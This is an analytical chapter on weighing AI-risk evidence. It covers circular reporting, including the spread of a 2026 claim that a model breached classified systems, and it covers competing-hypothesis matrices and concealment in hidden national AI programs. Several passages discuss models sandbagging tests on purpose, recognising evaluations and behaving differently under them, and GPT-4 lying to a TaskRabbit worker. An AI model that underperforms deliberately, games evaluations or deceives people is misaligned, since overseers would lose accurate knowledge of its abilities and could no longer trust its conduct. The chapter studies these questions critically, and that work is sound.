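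The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence describes how a foreign intelligence service told the CIA, in reports from October 2001 to March 2002, that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. In November 2002, a French official told the State Department that France also had information, which it believed, about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. In March 2003, the US government learned that France had based its assessment on the same documents the United States had given to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Within days, the agency announced that the documents were forgeries.

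But some reports about African uranium did not come from the forgeries. The British government had made a similar claim, and its 2004 Butler review concluded that the claim was based on other intelligence and that Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. Finding one circular chain of reports therefore doesn't show that every report on the subject belongs to it.

### What a copied report is worth

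Suppose an assessor thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true, and three reports then support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of 87%. If all three repeat the same original source, only the first counts, so the odds rise to 3:4, a probability of 43%.

Often the assessor doesn't know whether a report is a copy. Suppose a source working independently would report the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gives the ratio of 3. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a later report simply copies the first. A copy appears whether the claim is true or not, so the later report's likelihood ratio is:

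$$\frac{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.2}=\frac{0.8}{0.6}\approx 1.33$$

The three reports together have a ratio of 3 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 5.3. That raises the probability from 20% to 57%.

This calculation assumes that each later source decides separately whether to copy. Several newspapers might instead all take the story from the same news agency, or all do their own reporting. If there is a 50% chance of each, the three reports raise the probability only to about 50%. The difference becomes enormous as the number of reports grows:

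| Number of reports | All independent | Each later report has a separate 50% chance of being a copy | 50% chance that all the later reports are copies, otherwise none are | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 43% | 43% |

In the fourth column, 20 reports support the claim less than three do. If 20 sources were independent, all of them would report even a true claim only about once in 27,000 times. Their complete agreement is therefore strong evidence that they copied, and if they did, the assessor has only one report. An assessor who finds 20 articles with the same story and no dissent should usually look for a shared source, such as a news agency or a press release, before raising the probability further.

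### Whether readers notice

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people make this adjustment. In each of their five experiments, 240 people read invented articles or essays and rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. One group read four texts in favor of the claim, each citing a different source, and one text against it. A second group also read four texts in favor and one against, but all four favorable texts cited the same source. A baseline group read one text on each side.

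The first experiment used the claim that Japan's economy would continue to improve. The second used student essays about a Swedish tax policy, and all the favorable essays contained the same six facts, so reading more of them gave people no extra information. The third and fourth went back to Japan's economy. The fifth was about whether a bear had been on a school campus. The table shows how far each group's average rating was above the baseline.

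| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| 2. Swedish tax policy | 12 points | 11 points |
| 3. Japan's economy, after a question about which sources the articles cited | 14 points | 11 points |
| 4. Japan's economy, only people who had said beforehand that different sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
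| 5. A bear on campus | 23 points | 4 points |

The difference between one source and four was statistically significant only for the bear. People had noticed the repetition, since they could usually identify the cited sources afterwards. The fourth experiment is less clear than the others because its comparison included only 79 people and could easily have missed a real difference of 6 points. After dropping the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings in the third experiment, Yousif and colleagues found that people did partly discount the repeated source.

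The readers' judgment is partly defensible, because four journalists who choose the same economist may have checked that the economist is good. The student essays weaken this explanation, since students couldn't have verified the claims, but a reader might still assume that the students had picked the most persuasive source. Anyone could have seen the bear, and three more articles about one witness don't add a witness.

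Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, suggested another reason. In their experiments, people gave more weight to several sources than to one repeated source when the materials made clear that the several sources had used independent data. When this was ambiguous, the illusion returned. So readers in the earlier experiments may have undervalued the different sources rather than overvalued the repeated one, perhaps because they suspected that four economists had all used the same statistics.

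The participants were members of the public, and analysts may do better. But most claims about AI risk are more like the claims about the economy than the one about the bear, because readers can't observe the evidence directly and have to rely on someone's interpretation. Report writers would help them by writing "three articles, all citing one test" instead of listing three references.

### "Almost all of our classified systems"

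In June 2026, one remark about Mythos quickly turned into many reports. On June 11, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that this took hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Rudd wasn't at the hearing. The Senate Banking Committee's official hearing page, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, none from the NSA.

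Shashank Joshi quoted Warner accurately in The Economist on June 14, and the quotation went viral about a week later. Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, a summary for the news app Inshorts, dropped "almost" from the headline. It credited The Economist and sent readers to a third outlet, RT, for more. The next day, TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) described Warner's remark as "Senate testimony", although it warned that no government agency had confirmed it. Both articles also changed "our classified systems" to the NSA's systems, though Warner may have meant the whole government's.

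Joshi tried to correct the impression on June 21. He wrote that it "would be a mistake to read that literally", that the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats. The claim about tools and conditions was an inference, but *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*, in Tom's Hardware, presented it as fact and added that the tools were "defensive" and the conditions "simulated". The article also dated the test to June 11, the day of the hearing. The hearing started at 10 a.m., which would have left Rudd very little time to learn the result and tell Warner.

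The fact-checks had the same problem. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* said that Warner had been describing an internal test, and cited the International Business Times. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* also described a test on government networks but gave no source for it, so a reader who saw both articles still had only one unsourced statement.

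Better evidence came on June 23, when *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quoted a US official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. This did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

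Other outlets then repeated this account. Newspapers in Maine and Canada and an American television station ran the Associated Press story on their websites under the same headline. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the account to a US official. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented it as something "the US Government confirmed", a strong conclusion to draw from one person who wouldn't be named. On June 25, Pakistan's Express Tribune ran Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) under a subheading that credited Warner's quotation directly to the NSA chief.

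The main routes look like this:

- Rudd → Warner (June 11) → The Economist (June 14) → Mishra (June 21), TechSpot and Tom's Hardware (June 22)
- Unnamed official → Finley (June 23) → Fadilpašić and Constantin (June 24), Reuters (June 25)

So there are at most two independent origins, and they support different parts of the claim:

| Part of the claim | Warner, citing Rudd | The unnamed official | Independent origins, at most |
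|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos found flaws in classified systems | Implied | Yes | 2 |
| It did something significant within hours | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| It broke into the systems | Yes | Not confirmed | 1 |
| It broke into almost all of them | Yes | Not confirmed | 1 |

Even the 2s could be too high, because Finley doesn't say how the official knew of the test, and the official may have learned of it from Rudd or from the same internal summary. The correction also rests on this one person. It is weaker than many readers probably assumed, since the official didn't say that Mythos had failed to break in.

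Both men may also have had a motive for their accounts. According to Straight Arrow, Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, and a dramatic example helped his case. An official might want to play down a weakness in government networks. Suppose an assessor starts at 20% for the claim that Mythos broke into almost all the systems within hours. Giving Warner's statement a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to 43%. If the assessor thinks an official would give the later account 30% of the time if the claim were true and 60% if it were false, the ratio for that account is 0.5, and the probability falls to 27%. If the assessor thinks the figure is 60% either way, the probability stays at 43%. The other articles barely affect this calculation, and no number of them can justify a credibility rating of 1.

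### One survey, one test, many citations

The AI risk literature has less dramatic versions of the same problem. In a 2023 talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from an inability to control AI. Many articles and speeches have repeated the figure, which comes from one 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. The survey drew responses from 738 researchers, about 17% of those contacted. Only about 160 people answered the question behind the figure, and it covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction.

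The group's next survey is partly independent evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports on 2,778 respondents. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. This result makes it less likely that the earlier one was an accident of a small sample. But the surveys had similar questions and low response rates, so if worried researchers were more likely to reply, both results could be too high for the same reason.

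Another example is the story of GPT-4 deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model claimed to have a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. OpenAI described the episode when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and so did the testers, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. Books and articles about AI deception have retold it since. All of these accounts describe one test, in which a researcher helped the model, so together they count as one piece of evidence about whether models deceive people. Later experiments on deception are separate evidence.

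### Tracing a claim to its origins

An assessor can trace most claims with a short procedure:

1. Split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately, as with "broke into" and "almost all".
2. For each report, find whom it credits for each part, then go to that source and do the same again.
3. Write down any change in wording along the way, especially a lost "almost", a guess that has become a fact, or a new name for the speaker.
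4. Group the reports by origin, and count origins instead of reports.
5. Check whether different origins depend on the same test, dataset or briefing.

Shared mistakes can help show whether a report that credits no source was copied. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that one report was copied from another, then finds the same misspelled name in both. If a copy would repeat the error 50% of the time and independent writers would both make it 1% of the time, the chance of copying rises to 98%. But the error has to be unusual. Several outlets wrote that Mythos had entered the NSA's systems, but each could have made that mistake independently because Rudd runs the NSA.

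An assessor tracing one route can stop at someone who observed the event or at a record made at the time. The recording of the June 11 hearing settles what Warner said, but to establish what Rudd said, the assessor has to trace the route back to Rudd. The assessor may also have to stop at an anonymous source or a classified document, and should then count that route as at most one origin and tell readers where it ended.

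It is also reasonable to stop checking sources early if the answer can't affect the decision. With the three reports in the earlier example, the probability is 43% if all of them are copies and 87% if none are. A company that would check its access logs above 30% can do so immediately. If it would shut down its servers only above 60%, it first needs to find out where the second and third reports came from.

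## Weighing evidence when rival explanations predict the same thing

A report from a reliable, independent source may still not help an assessor choose between two explanations, because both may predict it. Diagnosticity is how well a piece of evidence separates rival explanations, and the likelihood ratio measures it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause fever.

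A clean safety test can have the same weakness. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that a model is safe, and the model then passes a test that a safe model would pass 95% of the time. An unsafe model that recognized the test might behave well until it was over, and so pass 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 95 to 90, and the result raises the assessor's belief only from 70% to 71%. If an unsafe model would pass just 40% of the time, the same result would raise it to 85%. (These figures are illustrative.)

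A failure would be more informative. The safe model fails 5% of the time and the test-aware one 10%, so a failure lowers the belief that the model is safe from 70% to 54%. A test can therefore be worth running even if a pass would barely change that belief.

### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected articles written for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. The chapter on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) starts from a complaint about how most analysts work. They pick the answer they suspect is right and check whether the evidence supports it, without noticing that most of the same evidence supports other answers too. ACH makes them compare all the answers at once:

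1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and mark whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove rows that don't help to separate them.
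5. Try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check how the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

In the first step, Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis that is merely unproven. In 1998 US intelligence agencies reported no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. The lack of signs was weak evidence against a test, because a government planning one had good reason to hide the preparations. Heuer advises analysts who want to write "there is no evidence that" to ask first whether they could expect to see any if the claim were true.

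### A low score with three explanations

Suppose a new model solves only 15% of the tasks in a test of hacking ability, although assessors expected about half based on its skill at ordinary programming. The model may lack the ability. The testers may have drawn it out poorly, for example by giving the model unsuitable tools. Or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

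In the matrix below, C means consistent and I means inconsistent. Each percentage is the probability of the observation if that column's explanation is true. The numbers are illustrative.

| | It lacks the ability | The testers drew it out poorly | It underperformed on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Belief before these observations* | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| It scored low | C, 100% | C, 100% | C, 100% |
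| Its written reasoning never mentions a test | C, 90% | C, 90% | C, 80% |
| It still scored low with better tools and more attempts | C, 90% | I, 20% | C, 80% |
| It did no better on similar tasks that looked like ordinary work | C, 90% | C, 90% | I, 40% |
| It solved the easy tasks and failed the hard ones | C, 90% | C, 70% | C, 50% |
| *Belief after these observations* | 89% | 8% | 3% |

To get the new beliefs in the last row, the assessor multiplies the starting belief in each column by the percentages below it, which gives 0.394, 0.034 and 0.013, and then divides each product by the total of all three.

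The first two observations barely help distinguish the three explanations. All three were meant to explain the low score, and a sandbagging model's output might well contain no mention of a test. Removing both rows changes each final probability by at most half a percentage point. To get observations that do separate the explanations, the assessor had to rerun the test with better tools and change how the tasks looked.

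The conclusion depends most on the rerun. If the new tools were hardly better than the old ones, a poorly tested model would still score low perhaps 60% of the time instead of 20%, and the chance that the testers are to blame would rise from 8% to 20%. The conclusion also depends on how well the tasks were disguised. If a sandbagging model would usually recognize them as tests, the 40% estimate should be about 85%, which would double the chance of sandbagging to 6%.

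Among future indicators, a large jump in the score after a little extra training would be strong evidence against a lack of ability, but it wouldn't help distinguish poor testing from sandbagging. Poor testing would be more likely if a second team with more time got a higher score, while scores that fell whenever the tasks looked more like a test would suggest sandbagging.

Testers sometimes fail to draw out a model's full ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models could tell tests from real use by asking them questions about transcripts. Questions that worked well for one model could produce answers little better than chance from another. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised the measured ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

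### Can models tell a test from real use?

On that scale, the 12 models in the study scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the model would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

Li and colleagues asked the models outright, so their result shows only what models can do when asked. But models also raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on some tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of a later model, Sonnet 4.5.

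If a model doesn't mention a test, that is much weaker evidence. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, silence is no evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. That is slightly too strong, because the strength of the evidence depends on how often an aware model would mention the test. If it would do so a third of the time, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of unawareness. If it would do so 1% of the time, the ratio is about 1.01. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests in under 1% of cases, so their silence is almost no evidence of unawareness.

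A model may also recognize a test without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which the rate of complying with requests changed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behavior. So awareness can affect behavior, but an assessor shouldn't assume that it does in any particular model.

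Evaluation awareness may not be a single ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

Disguising tests better can't entirely solve the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many dangerous behaviors could occur only in high-stakes tasks that nobody currently gives to models. However realistic the setting, a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. For those tasks, an assessor may have to accept that a clean result barely changes a 70% belief, and look for other evidence.

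### Lessons from ape-language research

Some researchers think the field has been too quick to attribute intent to AI models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) examines claims that models are "scheming", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. It compares these claims with research from the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning language.

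In the most famous example, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers wrote down such feats without working out how often an animal signing more or less at random would produce one. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim might have learned only that a flurry of signs brought food or tickles.

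Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in research on scheming. They also see missing control conditions, unclear theories and descriptions of models as if they had intentions. In one sandbagging study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. A model that was merely following instructions would do the same, so the likelihood ratio between scheming and obedience is about 1.

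In another study they describe, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Obedience is a weaker explanation here, because nobody had told the model to fail. But the researchers had supplied both the goal and the reason for failing, and the result doesn't show how often a model would find such a reason in an ordinary test.

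Summerfield and colleagues also object to the claim that models "know" when they are being tested. A model can judge whether a transcript comes from a test without knowing whether it is being tested itself, just as a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The objection was to an earlier study, but it also applies to Li and colleagues, whose models judged transcripts too. It is weaker when a model brings up testing unprompted in the middle of a task. Summerfield and colleagues call such reasoning suggestive, but warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

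They don't argue that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. In the low-score matrix, their critique mainly affects how likely an assessor thinks sandbagging is before seeing the evidence. Given the same observations, an assessor who started at 2% would end at about 0.5%, and one who started at 30% would end at about 10%.

One reply is that scheming could be so catastrophic that researchers should accept weaker evidence for it. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an issue shouldn't affect how anyone weighs the evidence. That seems right for estimating how likely scheming is, but the stakes can still affect what to do about the risk. For example, a 3% chance of sandbagging might justify another week of tests before a release.

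### Trials of ACH

The US government's handbook of analytic techniques calls ACH highly effective, but according to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the handbook cites no evidence for this. Mandel and his colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of the same 50 people, so both papers report the same trial.

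The analysts had to judge which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that the man was from the Conda tribe, the most likely of the four. Half the analysts, chosen at random, had just received half a day's training in ACH and had to use it. The others could use any method they liked.

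| | ACH | Any method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |

The differences in choices, errors and totals were not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that ACH reduced accuracy. It does show that analysts trained in ACH were less likely to use the population shares. An analyst who weighed all 12 features perfectly but ignored the shares would have narrowly picked the Acanda, which is the least likely tribe because it makes up only 5% of the population.

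ACH helped the analysts recognize useful evidence. Their ratings of the 12 features had an average correlation of 0.68 with the features' real usefulness, compared with 0.17 among analysts who didn't use ACH. But within the ACH group, analysts with better ratings were hardly more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH gets people to study each row carefully but then has them combine the rows using a poor rule.

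Most of the ACH group also departed from the method. Dhami and colleagues found that only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as their training required, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently. The trial therefore tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it, which may be what matters most to an agency deciding whether to teach it.

Whitesmith ran a trial in 2016 with a more realistic task. The scenario, described in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020), was a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. The version of ACH then taught to British analysts did not significantly reduce either confirmation bias (the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes) or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. However, the trial was small and had only about a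 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used a larger sample, 227 Canadian graduates. Each participant judged six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check and two informants' reports with Admiralty grades. The cases had no true answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another and with what that person had said the grades meant.

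Participants who used ACH did no better on any of these checks than those who did not. Their answers to equivalent cases were slightly less consistent, differing by 22 points on average compared with 18. They also gave weight to evidence that favored neither hypothesis, about 32% as much as they gave to perfectly diagnostic evidence, when they should have given it none. The participants were members of the public who had seen a single slide about ACH, so the result may not apply to trained analysts.

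The main favorable result comes from a 2008 study of 24 people. According to Dhami and colleagues' summary, ACH reduced confirmation bias among participants with no experience of analysis but not among those with some. The trials give no good reason to think that ACH makes experienced analysts more accurate, though they are too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

### Why the matrix can fail

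Marking evidence as "consistent" with a hypothesis doesn't record how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. In the example at the start, an unsafe model passes a safety test 40% of the time. An assessor could reasonably mark a pass as consistent with both a safe and an unsafe model and delete the row, losing evidence that should have raised the belief that the model is safe from 70% to 85%.

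Counting only the inconsistent marks can also lead analysts who agree about the evidence to different conclusions. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against B. ACH scores a mild inconsistency as −1 and a strong one as −2. An analyst who gives all three items against B −2 gets −5 for A and −6 for B, and so prefers A. One who is slower to use −2 might give all three −1, which brings B to −3 and makes it the clear favorite. A third gives two of them −2 and the other −1, and gets a tie.

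The rows may also depend on one another. If the testers of the low-scoring model ran it again with the same tools, the tools would have the same faults, so the new row should change very little. Treating that row as independent would lower the chance that they had drawn out the model's ability poorly from 8% to 2%. Likewise, an unsafe model that recognizes the first of ten safety tests will probably recognize the other nine, so ten clean results are weaker evidence than ten independent ones, which would raise a 70% belief that the model is safe to 80%. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated items as separate evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see.

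A matrix also can't assign a probability to a hypothesis that nobody listed. For example, the program that scored the hacking test might have marked correct answers as wrong. Better tools and disguised tasks wouldn't reveal this, but reading 20 of the model's answers probably would.

*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, argues more broadly that Heuer and his later collaborator Randolph Pherson blame failures on bias and emotion and neglect errors of logic.

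### The case for keeping it

Heuer anticipated several of these problems. In the chapter, he calls a count of inconsistencies only a rough ranking and insists that the analyst, "not the matrix, must make the decision". He suggests replacing the matrix's marks with numbers where useful, by asking how probable each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Those are the probabilities used to calculate a likelihood ratio. An analyst could also add a row for how common each possibility was beforehand. These points support a better version of ACH than most trainees seem to use.

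Mandel and colleagues expected supporters of ACH to object that real intelligence problems never come with a complete set of hypotheses and exact percentages. They answer that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This argument is persuasive about weighing evidence but not about finding hypotheses. The trial gave all participants the four tribes as hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed, which may be its greatest value.

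Heuer also values the matrix as a record. Two assessors who disagree about sandbagging can compare their matrices and find that they differ only on whether a model would recognize disguised tasks, which they can then test.

Supporters sometimes argue that agencies need some method, and Mandel and colleagues found a simple alternative: adjust each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then average them across analysts. With all 50 analysts, this cut the average error from 23 points to 9, and averaging just three people gave much of the benefit. Some of the gain is less impressive than it looks, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging more sets of numbers improved the ranking of the tribes only when the numbers came from analysts.

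An AI team can combine the two approaches by listing the explanations together, then having three people fill in the probabilities separately before averaging the results. If one person puts 40% where another puts 85%, the team can test that disagreement next.

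## Allowing for concealment and deception

A matrix of rival explanations is only as reliable as the evidence in it, and people who know what analysts look for can hide evidence or plant it. Denial means hiding true information from an observer, and deception means leading the observer to believe something false. The owners of the factory in the truck driver's report would be practicing denial if they moved their explosives indoors before each satellite pass, and deception if they stacked empty fertilizer sacks in the yard for the satellite to photograph.

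More collection may fill a gap left by denial, but deception supplies false information, and collecting more through the same channel may only bring in more of it. The analyst then needs a source that the deceiver doesn't control.

### The deception checklists

The introduction to the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* lists concealment among the reasons foreign intentions and capabilities are hard to understand. Heuer and Pherson's handbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* has four checklists for this problem. The right-hand column applies them to an imaginary country that has promised to stop training large AI models.

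| Checklist | Main questions | The country that promised to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | What would the deceiver gain, and what would exposure cost? What channels could it use, and could it tell whether the story was working? | A secret lead in AI could be very valuable, and the government decides which buildings inspectors may enter. |
| Past practice | Has it deceived before, and does this case fit the pattern? | It once hid weapons work from inspectors. |
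| The source's exposure to manipulation | Could the deceiver control or feed the source? Does the source have direct access? | The main source is an engineer whose family still lives there. |
| Evaluation of the evidence | Does the critical evidence hold up? Do different kinds of source conflict? Is anything missing that ought to be there? | Electricity records show a small load, but satellite images show cooling equipment for a large one. |

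Heuer and Pherson advise analysts to be especially suspicious when information arrives at a critical moment, when the analysis depends on a single item, or when believing the item would lead a government to commit major resources.

The questions about motive and past practice can only show that deception is plausible. Nearly every government has reasons to hide military work and some means of doing it, so an analyst who relied on those questions alone would suspect them all. The conflict between the electricity records and the satellite images is much better evidence of deception, because the two would seldom conflict if the country were honest.

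### Opposite mistakes about Soviet and Iraqi weapons

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its program to make them. Much of the work took place in the institutes of Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and other medicines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes an effort that employed tens of thousands of people. Western agencies suspected some military laboratories, but they knew little about Biopreparat's real purpose until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

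The Soviet government also used deception. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. US agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official story plausible. Meselson later led a team that mapped the cases and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

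Equipment for growing bacteria looks much the same whether it is used to make a vaccine or a weapon. Photographs of Biopreparat's buildings were therefore consistent with either use, and better photographs would have done little to show which was the real one. Pasechnik could tell because he knew what the equipment was for.

Analysts assessing Iraq made the opposite mistake. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons program from UN inspectors until 1995, and US agencies had underestimated its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, so by 2002 analysts expected concealment. The Silberman-Robb commission criticized them for dismissing the lack of evidence as a result of concealment. It also found that they may have mistaken an increase in satellite photography for an increase in activity at suspected chemical weapons sites.

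The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that the country had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about whether Iraq still had them, partly to deter Iran. Analysts were right that Iraq was hiding something, but part of what it was hiding was that it no longer had these weapons.

A deception hypothesis is dangerous because it can explain away any evidence. If analysts take a truck outside a depot as a sign of weapons, and an empty depot as a sign that someone has moved them, no observation can count against the theory. But the depot is certain to be empty if there are no weapons and only might be if there are some, so finding it empty should make analysts less confident that weapons exist, even if only slightly.

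Discussions of Chinese AI sometimes have the same problem. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a military complex may conceal a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across all intellectual tasks. Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and added that a government with such a program would try to conceal it. That is true, but the lack of evidence still doesn't support the suggestion. It is also only weak evidence against it, because Webster describes the search as preliminary and non-specialist.

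The Washington Times (2025) quoted Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressionally chartered commission on China, as saying he assumes that China's best AI is "behind the curtain" and adding, "We should assume that at all times." This may be a sensible precaution for a defense planner, but it is much less useful as an estimate of what China has, because someone who holds the assumption at all times can't learn that it is wrong.

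Heuer warned analysts not to reject the possibility of deception just because they see no signs of it. Good deception leaves few signs, so analysts need to search systematically before ruling it out.

### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a country has a hidden AI program, and a search that never gives false alarms finds nothing. If *p* is the starting probability and *d* is the chance that the search would detect a program that exists, the new probability is:

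$$P(\text{program}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

If a search would detect the program 30% of the time, this is (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.91, or about 23%.

| Chance that the search would detect a program | Belief in the program after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

"We searched and found nothing" could therefore mean almost any probability between 4% and 30%. An assessor who reports a clean search should estimate *d* and explain the estimate.

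The 90% row has a counterpart in nuclear inspection. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), international safeguards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. Inspectors can look for a diversion by comparing what is in a plant with what the country has declared. They have no inventory to check against at a site the country never declared, so AI assessors shouldn't apply the 90% figure to hidden data centers.

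A search can also be good at finding one kind of program and nearly useless for finding another. Suppose the 30% consists of a 15% chance of one large hidden site and a 15% chance of a network of small ones. A satellite survey would detect the large site 90% of the time and the network 5% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a large site falls to about 2%, but the chance of a network rises slightly, to 17%, because the survey has nearly eliminated one of the alternatives. Repeating the survey would barely change the 17% estimate, but a different method, such as interviewing engineers, might change it much more.

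### Looking for a hidden national AI program

Training an advanced model takes many specialized chips, and the chips need power and cooling. Researchers often measure a site in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how the visible signs fade as a site gets smaller:

| Size of site | Approximate power | What someone outside could see |
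|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
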